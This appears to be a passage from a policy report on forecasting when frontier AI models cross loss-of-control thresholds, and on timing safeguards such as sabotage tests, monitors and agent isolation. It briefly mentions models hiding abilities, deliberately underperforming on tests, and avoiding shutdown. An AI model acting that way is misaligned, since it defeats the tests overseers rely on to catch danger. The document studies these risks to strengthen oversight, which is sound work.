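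The developer can make this drift visible. The forecasters should submit their percentiles before they learn which probability would trigger spending on a safeguard. Managers should compare the date given to the AI Office with the dates the company gives investors and uses to plan its computing needs, since all of them describe the same models. Someone should also count the manual adjustments in each direction. If each adjustment were equally likely to go either way, the chance of eight in a row moving the date later would be 1 in 256.

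The developer could also bias the stress tests by running only those that move the forecast date in the direction it prefers. For example, it could test only a stricter pass mark and a slower trend, which both make the date later. To prevent this, the developer should choose the tests before it sees any results and publish every result with the forecast.

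## Checking earlier forecasts against what happened

Stress tests can show where a forecast is fragile, but we can only tell whether a forecaster's probabilities tend to be right by comparing them with outcomes. This comparison requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number.

### Three ways to score a date

The simplest rule is the Brier score, which works for questions of the form "Will a model cross the threshold by this date?" It is

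(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The illustrative developer gave a 32% chance of a crossing within 12 months. If a model crosses in that time, the developer scores (0.32 − 1)², or 0.46. If none does, it scores 0.32², or 0.10.

A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability it believes. If the developer believes the probability is 32% and says so, its expected score is 0.32 × 0.46 + 0.68 × 0.10, or about 0.22. If it says 10% to avoid alarming anyone, its expected score worsens to 0.27.

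The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. It is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The developer would score 1.14 if a crossing happened within 12 months and 0.39 if it didn't. The two rules differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. If a crossing happened, someone who had given it a 2% chance would have a Brier score of 0.96, about twice the developer's, but a logarithmic score of 3.9, more than three times the developer's. Someone who had given it a 0% chance would have an infinite logarithmic score.

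The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

Here H(t) is 0 before the crossing and 1 afterwards, so the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The result is in months. If a forecaster names one date with certainty, the result is how many months off that date was.

The table compares the developer's forecast with a much narrower one that the developer might have taken from a trend line's confidence interval. The narrower forecast has a 10th percentile of 14 months and a 90th percentile of 23 months. For the logarithmic score, q is roughly the forecast probability for the month in which the crossing happened.

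| Crossing in month | CRPS, original | CRPS, narrow | Log score, original | Log score, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 17 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 54 | 23 | 34 | 5.6 | 19 |

*Illustrative figures. Lower is better.*

The narrow forecast gets the better score if the crossing comes in month 18 and the worse score if it comes early or late. The logarithmic score penalises its overconfidence severely, while the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does so only mildly. The CRPS also penalises the original forecast much more for a crossing in month 54 than for one in month 6, even though that forecast made both equally unlikely and the early crossing is more dangerous. A developer should therefore report the logarithmic score alongside the CRPS.

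The developer can't calculate either score for the full curve until a model crosses the capability threshold, which may never happen. In the meantime, it can calculate Brier scores at fixed deadlines, such as every six months.

### Why a few thresholds prove little

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, and checking this takes many forecasts. Suppose the developer gives 80% ranges for when five thresholds will be reached, and three of the actual dates fall inside them. A well-calibrated forecaster would get exactly three about 20% of the time, and a forecaster whose "80%" ranges contain the date only half the time would do so about 31% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes them. With 50 independent thresholds, the first would average 40 hits and the second 25, which would make them easy to tell apart. But no developer has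 50 thresholds, and the few it has are not independent because they depend on the same trend in AI progress.

A full season of questions can be too few to show which of two good forecasting teams is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. If the teams had been equally good, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

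Larger samples exist for forecasting in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. A platform with a good overall record may therefore still be poorly calibrated on dangerous AI capabilities.

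Forecasts of loss of control itself are even harder to check. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she saw a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of the year. If it doesn't happen, her Brier score will be 0.000025, and someone who said 5% will score 0.0025. Both are close to zero, the best possible score, even though the second forecaster thought the disaster was ten times as likely. Forecasters can build a track record on capabilities much faster.

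### Interim questions

A developer can get more data by forecasting events that resolve sooner. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making any prediction when it said powerful AI could arrive by early 2027, but wanted more precision and some intermediate predictions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites the public to predict benchmark scores, revenues, AI's effect on productivity and public opinion for a single year.

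The share of research that AI agents can do alone is an especially relevant interim measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of those two figures gives about 62% in April 2027. A forecaster could publish that number with a range and would know within months whether the range was too narrow. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the overall rate without any change in the models.

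The illustrative developer has already made one such prediction, that its next model will succeed about 75 times on the sabotage test. It could also predict each model's horizon, score with better tools and training end date. Five predictions for each of four models would give the developer 20 results before its median date for the threshold.

These results test only part of the forecast, because a developer could predict every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge how a score relates to a model's ability to sabotage.

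### How panels and surveys did

The closest precedent for a threshold forecast comes from the website AI Digest's 2025 survey, in which 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Three questions were about whether OpenAI would raise a risk level in its framework.

| Risk area | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
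|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but they are relevant. Model autonomy is close to loss of control because it covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement. As worded on Metaculus, the questions were about what OpenAI would report, so forecasters had to predict how candid the company would be as well as what its models could do. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters overestimated OpenAI's incentive to report low risk levels, although it thinks the main error on biological risk was underestimating how much models could help people without expertise.

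The same people did better on benchmarks.

| End-2025 question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
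| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The median expert surveyed in late 2025 for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problem set for the third quarter of 2025.

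The apparent five-year error comes from a set of only 15 problems, as a reader explains in a comment under the post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% corresponds to about two. The top four earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The panel still underestimated progress, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence of how much. In an earlier study, the institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

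The panel's forecasts for the 80% time horizon may turn out worse. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the longest such horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed. If the longest measured horizon doubled every four months from then, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

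Cotra made a similar error in January 2026, when she predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles were about 15, 24 and 40 hours. A month later METR estimated 12 hours or more for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on the trend since 2019. Extrapolating from 2025 alone, when the doubling time was about 3.5 months, would have given 54 hours. Her 2025 forecasts had been too high on most benchmarks.

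### How scenarios did

Progress was at first slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how far each measure had moved with how far it was predicted to move. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of progress in the scenario took about 18 months. In July the group raised its estimate to about 75%.

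The overall figure depends on how the group weighted its predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75% at the start of the year. Individual results also varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

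The group had two grades for time horizons. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. A developer should therefore store the numbers behind its forecast along with any chart.

By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In the grading at the start of the year, this had been one of the measures behind schedule. Other forecasters were also surprised. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

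Naam reaches the opposite conclusion using data on real work. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that *AI 2027* overestimates such task lengths by a factor of more than 100. But the chart in *AI 2027* covered tasks like METR's, and the forecasters expected real work to be harder. His figures are better evidence that benchmarks exaggerate usefulness than that the benchmark forecast was poor.

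An earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, also erred in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises his 2021 predictions for the next five years as largely correct, but AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

Forecast dates for distant milestones have also moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's forecasts became later during 2025, then earlier in each of its three updates from April to November 2026. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the first general AI system moved from May 2033 in December 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. Forecasts should change with new evidence, so a revision doesn't prove that the old forecast was bad. But if a forecaster's revisions nearly always go the same way, the forecaster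 is probably reacting too slowly. The three updates in 2026 are too few to show this, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each direction were equally likely.

### What the errors have in common

Many of these forecasters were wrong about the state of AI when they made their forecasts. The 2025 survey gave participants a revenue baseline of $4.7 billion, based partly on August 2024 data, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started with an estimate of time horizons that was one doubling too low. By contrast, *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, as its authors later concluded.

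A better baseline would have removed only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that applying a threefold increase, at the high end of what people assumed, to the correct revenue figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion. The assumed growth rate was the larger source of error, as it was for Cotra.

The record supports corrections in both directions to the illustrative developer's 18-month median. The median becomes 28 months if the developer's models progress at 65% of the pace it expects, as in the first grading of *AI 2027*, and about 9 months if they progress almost twice as fast as it expects, as in Cotra's revised guess. Both figures are well inside the developer's range of 6 to 54 months, which is some reassurance that the range is wide enough. The developer would gain more from checking that its starting point is current than from adjusting the median.

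### When a threshold changes before it resolves

The 2025 survey included a fourth question about OpenAI's framework, which was whether the risk level for persuasion would rise from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the organisers voided the question. Voiding it was fair to the forecasters, who had no control over the framework, but would be a poor rule for scoring a developer, because the developer could avoid a bad score by changing its own threshold.

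Suppose a developer gives ten separate thresholds a 30% chance each of being crossed, and its models cross five. The developer was too confident that its models would stay below the thresholds. But if it redefines three of those five thresholds shortly before models cross them and drops the forecasts, two of the remaining seven were crossed, or 29%, and its forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated.

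The developer should therefore keep the old question open, score it under the old rules and publish the new forecast beside it. Suppose the developer raises the pass mark on its sabotage test from 50% to 80% after six months. At the start, its median forecast would have been month 18 under the old rule and month 27 under the new one. Good test results have since moved these to months 16 and 25, which are now 10 and 19 months away. An outsider who saw only the headline figure go from 18 to 19 months would think little had changed. With both forecasts, the outsider can see that the models are improving faster than expected.

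To keep an old question open, the developer has to store the original test's tasks, monitor and permissions, and pay for a few more rounds of testing. Interim questions also require keeping the old test. METR changed its task set two weeks after Cotra made her January forecast, which raised the measured time horizon of the best model at the time from 4.8 hours to 5.3. A forecaster can handle a change of this size by stating in advance which version of the task set counts and reporting the score under both.

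Some past forecasting questions still have no clear answer. One is whether Anthropic had reached its threshold of a twofold speedup in AI research by August 2026, when it said publicly that it had not. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of Anthropic's report expressed less confidence, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

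A forecast can still be scored when it is unclear whether a model crossed the threshold. An outside judge with access to the evidence estimates the probability that it did, and the scorer uses that probability to weight the scores the forecast would get under each outcome. If the forecaster said 70% and the judge says 60%, the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49, or 0.25. The judge should not be the forecaster and should not know the forecast when making the estimate.

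## From a forecast to a decision

A company with a forecast of when models will cross a capability threshold still has to decide when to start building each safeguard. It should start once F(L), the probability that the threshold will be crossed within the safeguard's lead time L, exceeds α, the chance of being late that the company is willing to accept.

Suppose the illustrative developer wants to move its coding agents onto machines that cannot reach the systems it uses to train new models, and that the move takes 9 months. Its forecast gives about a 21% chance of a crossing in that time. If the developer accepts at most a 10% chance of being late, the new machines would have to be running within 6 months, the 10th percentile of its forecast, so it should have started 3 months ago.

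In general, the latest start date is the percentile that matches the tolerance, minus the lead time.

| Lead time | Chance of being late if started today | Latest start at 10% tolerance | Latest start at 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Under 0.1% | Month 5 | Month 8 |
| 3 months | 2% | Month 3 | Month 6 |
| 9 months | 21% | 3 months ago | Now |
| 12 months | 32% | 6 months ago | 3 months ago |
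| 24 months | 63% | 18 months ago | 15 months ago |

*Illustrative figures, rounded to the nearest month.*

A developer that has missed a start date can still reduce the risk. It could hire more people and finish the 9-month project in 6. It could postpone its next training runs by 3 months, which would lower the chance of being late to about 10% if the whole curve moved by the same amount. Or it could restrict what its agents may do until the new machines are ready.

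Lead times are also uncertain, which usually raises the chance of being late. If the project's lead time has a median of 9 months but an 80% range of 4.5 to 18 months, that chance rises from 21% to 25%.

The developer should write down its start dates instead of reapplying the rule every month. It should start the safeguard with a 3-month lead time by month 3. If no model has crossed by then, the chance of a crossing in the following 3 months is only 8%, so a fresh calculation would let the developer wait until month 4. The safeguard would then be ready in month 7, and the original forecast gave a 14% chance of a crossing by then. The developer should move a start date when new test results change the forecast, but not merely because time has passed.

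### Why the median is the wrong date to plan by

A manager who reads "18 months" might start the 9-month project in month 9 so that it finishes in month 18. There would then be a 50% chance that the project is late, and a 21% chance that a model crosses the threshold before work starts. If the project was late, the average gap without the safeguard would be about 8 months. If the developer started today, a gap would be less than half as likely and would last about 3 months on average.

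Planning by the median does make sense under one condition. Suppose each month that a safeguard is ready too early costs e, and each month that it is late costs l. The readiness date with the lowest expected cost is the one where

F(t) = e / (e + l).

The tolerance is 50% only if a month without a needed safeguard is as bad as a month of running it unnecessarily. A 10% tolerance means that the first is nine times as bad as the second, which is probably too low a ratio for loss of control. If the ratio is 99 to 1, the tolerance is 1%, and the developer would need the safeguard in about two and a half months.

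### Where the tolerance comes from

A company could also derive the tolerance from the amount of harm it is prepared to risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The company first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, preferably stated as a probability of a given harm per year. It then chooses key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a test, as proxies for the danger, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work.

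The company sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs. In a fictional example in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, requires a security standard called level 3. This is meant to keep the chance of cyberattacks causing $500 million of damage below 1% a year. Any two of capability, safeguards and risk determine the third, so a company that makes its models more capable has to strengthen its safeguards or admit that it is taking more risk. If it cannot reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development until it can.

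The illustrative developer can use the same logic to decide how high a chance of a late safeguard it can accept. It earlier estimated a 10% chance that a capable model is also inclined to sabotage, and a 20% chance that such a model gets past the remaining safeguards. A late safeguard therefore leads to a loss of control about 2% of the time. If the developer accepts a 0.2% chance of losing control this way, it can accept a 10% chance that the safeguard is late, since 0.002 / 0.02 = 0.10. If it accepts only a 0.02% chance of losing control this way, it can accept only a 1% chance that the safeguard is late.

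This calculation is no more reliable than the 2% figure, for which the developer has very little evidence. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps risk below the tolerance. They also think regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as is common in other high-risk industries such as aviation.

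Their framework fits the lead-time rule well in one respect. They recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run, partly because strong containment takes a long time to build and partly because commercial pressure grows as the release date approaches. The company would use scaling laws to predict which risk thresholds the new model will cross, then confirm the predictions by testing during training.

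The rule doesn't work for safeguards that nobody knows how to build, because a developer can't subtract an unknown lead time from a percentile. Past a certain level of capability, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that a model will not cause harm, perhaps from methods that can reliably detect deception inside it. In early 2025, no such method gave strong guarantees for language models. The sensible course is to start the research at once and wait until it succeeds before training a model that is likely to cross the threshold.

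### How forecasts set testing intervals and safety margins

The forecast also helps a developer decide how often to test. Suppose the developer in the example wants no more than a 5% chance that a model crosses the threshold between one test and the next. If it tests today, it can wait about 4.4 months before testing again. If it tests in month 6 and finds no crossing, it has to test again within about five and a half weeks, because the monthly risk has risen. Testing every three months would be more frequent than necessary at first but not frequent enough after month 3, because the chance of a crossing between months 3 and 6 is already about 8%.

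In practice, a developer would tie many of its tests to events. Under Measures 1.1 and 1.2 of the EU Code (Samwald et al.), each signatory defines and justifies trigger points for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. The triggers may depend on time, training compute, stages of development, user access or the tools a model can use.

Time-based and compute-based triggers for testing catch different problems. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a test at every doubling happens every 6 months. If growth rises to tenfold, the tests happen every 3.6 months without anyone revising the schedule. But a compute trigger may miss improvements made after training, so *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends using both.

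A safety margin serves a similar purpose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice in its chapter on misuse. The developer chooses a buffer, in effective compute or in months, and sets the alarm to go off when test results indicate that a model is that far from the threshold.

The illustrative developer needs a buffer of 13 months, because building the safeguard takes 9 months, up to 3 months may pass between tests, and staff need a month to run the test and decide what to do. At 4 months per doubling, the alarm should therefore go off 3.25 doublings of the time horizon before a crossing. On the line through the developer's test results, that corresponds to about 84 successes in 500 attempts. But if the horizon doubles every 2.4 months, the fast end of the developer's range, the alarm should go off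 at about 33 successes, and the newest model has already had 50.

An alarm without such a calculation behind it is hard to judge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no account of how large Google DeepMind's safety buffer is or what determines how often the company tests, and therefore gave its framework a score of 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. In principle, the Code requires more. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must account for possible safeguard failures and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company whose models reached capabilities earlier than it had forecast should therefore widen its margin.

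### How late a test may notice a crossing

The 13-month buffer depends on the test detecting the ability as soon as a model has it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests are less reliable.

They assume that dangerous capabilities lie on a single scale of severity, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and that evaluators estimate a model's danger by the most severe capability they manage to detect. Tests can miss an ability but never report one that isn't there. The sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which tests detect abilities around level u. If the threshold is at y* and the model has really reached level y, the chance that the evaluators have not yet noticed the crossing is

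exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

A developer can detect that a model has crossed a capability threshold only by using tests that are harder than the threshold but still within the model's ability. If its hardest tests are set at the threshold, the developer will learn of the crossing late or never.

In the examples the threshold is at 5 and AI advances by one level per time step. With a sensitivity of 2 throughout, the evaluators notice the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they take 1.5 steps and miss the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. Bova and colleagues then let the sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The stronger programme still misses only about 10% of crossings, but the weaker one misses 40%:

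exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.41.

When the weaker programme does detect the threshold, its average lag is 1.27 steps. This is shorter than 1.5 only because many of the slow detections have become misses. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, both programmes miss it more than 80% of the time.

If evaluators instead spend the whole budget on tests for severe dangers, they can eventually detect a crossing, but they badly underestimate earlier models and have little warning. Bova and colleagues advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. They also advise starting early, since a late start means spending more in less time and with less knowledge of the trend. The illustrative developer could follow this advice by adding two versions of its sabotage test, one with shorter tasks and a weaker monitor, and one with longer tasks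 and a stronger monitor.

The lags are measured in steps of AI progress, so a developer has to convert them into months. If one step were one doubling of the time horizon, or 4 months, the stronger programme would add 2 months to the 13-month buffer and the weaker one would add 6. With the weaker tests, the alarm should go off at about 44 successes, a threshold the newest model has also passed.

These figures illustrate how the lag arises, but they are not estimates for any real company. Bova and colleagues chose the sensitivities for illustration and found it hard to infer the sensitivity of published evaluations. They also acknowledge that their strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests could also reduce their sensitivity just where the danger is greatest. The qualitative advice still seems sound, because it depends mainly on tests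 missing some capabilities.

### How often the Code requires an update

Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must keep its framework, including the forecast, up to date. It must also assess the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, has been or will be materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues' examples of such grounds include an upcoming change in how the company develops models that would make the risks unacceptable, a serious incident or near miss (even one involving another company's similar model), and a model that has developed, or is likely to develop, materially different capabilities.

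In the assessment, the company checks whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed its own framework, identifies the safeguards it needs to keep following it, and makes a plan to fix any shortfall.

If a company relied on the annual assessment alone, its models could get most of the way to the threshold between one assessment and the next. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows eightfold in a year, so the horizon of the illustrative developer's best model would go from 16 hours to 128. On the developer's fitted line, successes on the sabotage test would rise from 50 to about 160 out of 500. With METR's fastest doubling time, the horizon would reach about 275 hours, not far short of the 365 hours at which the line meets the threshold.

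The "reasonable grounds" clause could shorten the interval considerably. A developer that forecasts an eightfold increase already believes that its models are likely to develop materially different capabilities, so on a strict reading it should reassess now. The Code's wording also allows a company to wait and argue that its framework remains adequate because it anticipated this growth.

A signatory must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, but the forecast is part of the framework, not that report. Even six months is one and a half doublings. The developer would do better to recalculate its forecast after each new model and at least every 4 months. Several of the developer's start dates fall within the next 12 months or have already passed, so an annual review would come too late to set them. The assessment also covers only the next 12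 months, so it could leave out a safeguard that takes two years to build.

### MIRI's objection

Some critics think this approach suggests more understanding than companies have. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, though its authors speak only for themselves.

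Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies treat a test result as conclusive evidence of what a model can do. A test gives only a lower bound on ability, yet the frameworks make little or no allowance for tests that miss a dangerous capability. Setting a warning level below the dangerous threshold helps only if tests detect that a model has reached it, and a capable model may learn to hide an ability soon after acquiring it. OpenAI's framework at the time called for tests at least whenever effective compute had more than doubled, but Collman and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether a smaller increase could produce a dangerous capability. They also found that none of the five frameworks provided for estimating probabilities.

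A threshold forecast helps most with the last point. The Code's forecasting duty came later, but a company can meet it without giving probabilities. A forecast can also include the chance that a test has missed something. If the illustrative developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its newest model already has the ability, the chance that the 9-month safeguard is late rises from 21% to 29%. No start date then keeps the chance of being late within a 10% tolerance, which is a useful warning. Collman and colleagues want companies to state such numbers, even when they are guesses, and to update them.

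Whether testing at intervals can work depends on how smoothly capabilities grow. Shah and colleagues assume that general capability will not jump sharply when inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They allow for fast progress in calendar time, since AI may speed up AI research. Under their assumption, a safety buffer measured in effective compute would still be adequate if progress sped up enough to use up a buffer measured in months. If capabilities do jump, both buffers could fail without warning. The evidence so far gives the assumption some support, but it comes from models weaker than those that could cause loss of control.

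Forecasting cannot resolve the rest of the objection. A forecast covers only the thresholds a company has thought of, so it misses dangerous abilities that nobody has listed. Collman and colleagues also believe that an honest estimate of the total risk would show that companies should stop. The lead-time rule does not address this claim, because it assumes that an adequate safeguard exists and only has to be ready in time.

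### Whether a date does harm

A forecast date can also give people an excuse to wait. A manager who hears that a dangerous capability is 18 months away may put off the safeguard and spend the money on something else. Bova and colleagues describe a similar danger in testing, where companies may invest less in tests and speed up development if evaluators see little sign that a distant threshold is approaching. Keeping the forecast confidential doesn't stop managers from delaying, because they would still read it.

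A better remedy is to give managers start dates. "Start by month 3" is harder to misread than "50% by month 18", and the company can check in month 3 whether anyone has started. It should also name the person responsible for each date and record any decision to miss one, with the reasons.

A published date could also spur competitors. If one company announces that its models will soon be able to do its researchers' work, others may hurry to get there first. Bova and colleagues argue that when a company can guess its rivals' release schedules, they act as soft deadlines and leave less time for testing. A forecast that revealed the dates of planned training runs could have the same effect.

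Publishing a range as wide as 6 to 54 months probably carries little risk, since competitors can already see public benchmark trends and each other's releases. The company can also confine sensitive details to the AI Office's copy. Collman and colleagues would prefer public estimates but would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the skill to spot inadequate plans and the power to halt dangerous work. But outsiders cannot score a forecast they never see, so a company worried about competitors could publish its percentiles a year late, along with the start dates it set and whether it met them.

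## What developers have published

Neither Meta's April 2026 framework nor Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gives percentiles, a range or a single year for when models will reach its loss-of-control threshold, so there is also no justification to assess. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI may include a date, and ruling that out would require reading each one in full.

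### Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI

Meta has not signed the EU Code, so it does not have to make the forecasts the Code requires, but it does make another kind. For each frontier model, Meta states what capabilities it expects the model to have and how much computing power it expects to need, and chooses a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies. During development, staff compare the model's performance with what they expected for that class to help them decide when to test further.

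This predicts how one model will perform, not when a model will cross a threshold. In its report on each model, Meta promises to publish test results for the reference class of comparable models, but not its own expectations, so readers won't be able to tell whether the model performed as Meta expected.

Meta notes that experts disagree considerably about how soon new capabilities could emerge, and it writes that many harms from loss of control may be unforeseeable, including when they would occur. Neither point is a good reason to leave out a date for the capability. Expert disagreement is a reason to give a wider range, and the harm is a separate event from a model gaining the capability. Meta also plans to develop safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) before its models have the abilities covered by its harder tests. To know when to start, it needs at least a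 rough idea of when those abilities will arrive.

A forecast for Meta's first-stage checkpoint may no longer be very useful. One way for a model to reach the checkpoint is to complete two-hour software tasks consistently. By May 2026, METR had already measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If time horizons double every four months, a company whose best model had half that horizon would reach two hours in about six weeks. It would be more useful for Meta to disclose whether a model has passed the checkpoint and to forecast when one will pass the harder tests.

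Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to a dated forecast because the company designed them to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. The public can't tell what probability "may" stands for or how far away the company expects the next assessment to be. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before its first external deployment, and later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, so the interval depends on the release schedule. For the illustrative developer, the chance of a crossing before the next assessment would be 2% if the assessment were three months away and 32% if it were a year away.

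The alerts in the September 2025 version also didn't cover most of what matters for loss of control. The assessment process covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, but not misalignment, because Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment was still exploratory. The AI research levels are relevant because the company thinks models that can speed up AI research may also be better able to undermine human control. But it may base those alerts on its own research progress instead of test scores, and outsiders can't check that progress from public benchmarks.

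The company also does not promise to tell the public when an alert goes off. It aims to share relevant information with governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for safeguards. Governments would therefore have no warning before a model reached that level.

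xAI's public framework has no tier for loss of control, so the public has no threshold for a date to refer to.

### Anthropic and the other signatories

A forecast by Anthropic could be in any of several documents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap and for Risk Reports, with rules on redaction and outside review. Anthropic has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses and mitigates risks including AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers for evaluating its models against them. Anthropic has therefore published more than xAI has about what a forecast would refer to.

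The Californian law requires frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could comply with both this law and the EU Code without publishing a prediction of when its models will become dangerous.

The Roadmap contains goals for Anthropic's own safety work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects, which it calls moonshots, and completing an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way. The change was sensible, because a goal to launch research can be met before the research produces a working safeguard.

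Readers can learn something about lead times from goals like these, but to judge whether a safeguard will be late, they also need a forecast of when models will cross the threshold. Suppose the illustrative developer announced that moving its agents to isolated machines would take nine months, but kept its forecast confidential. Outsiders could check whether the move finished on time, but they could not calculate the 21% chance that a model crosses the threshold before the move is finished.

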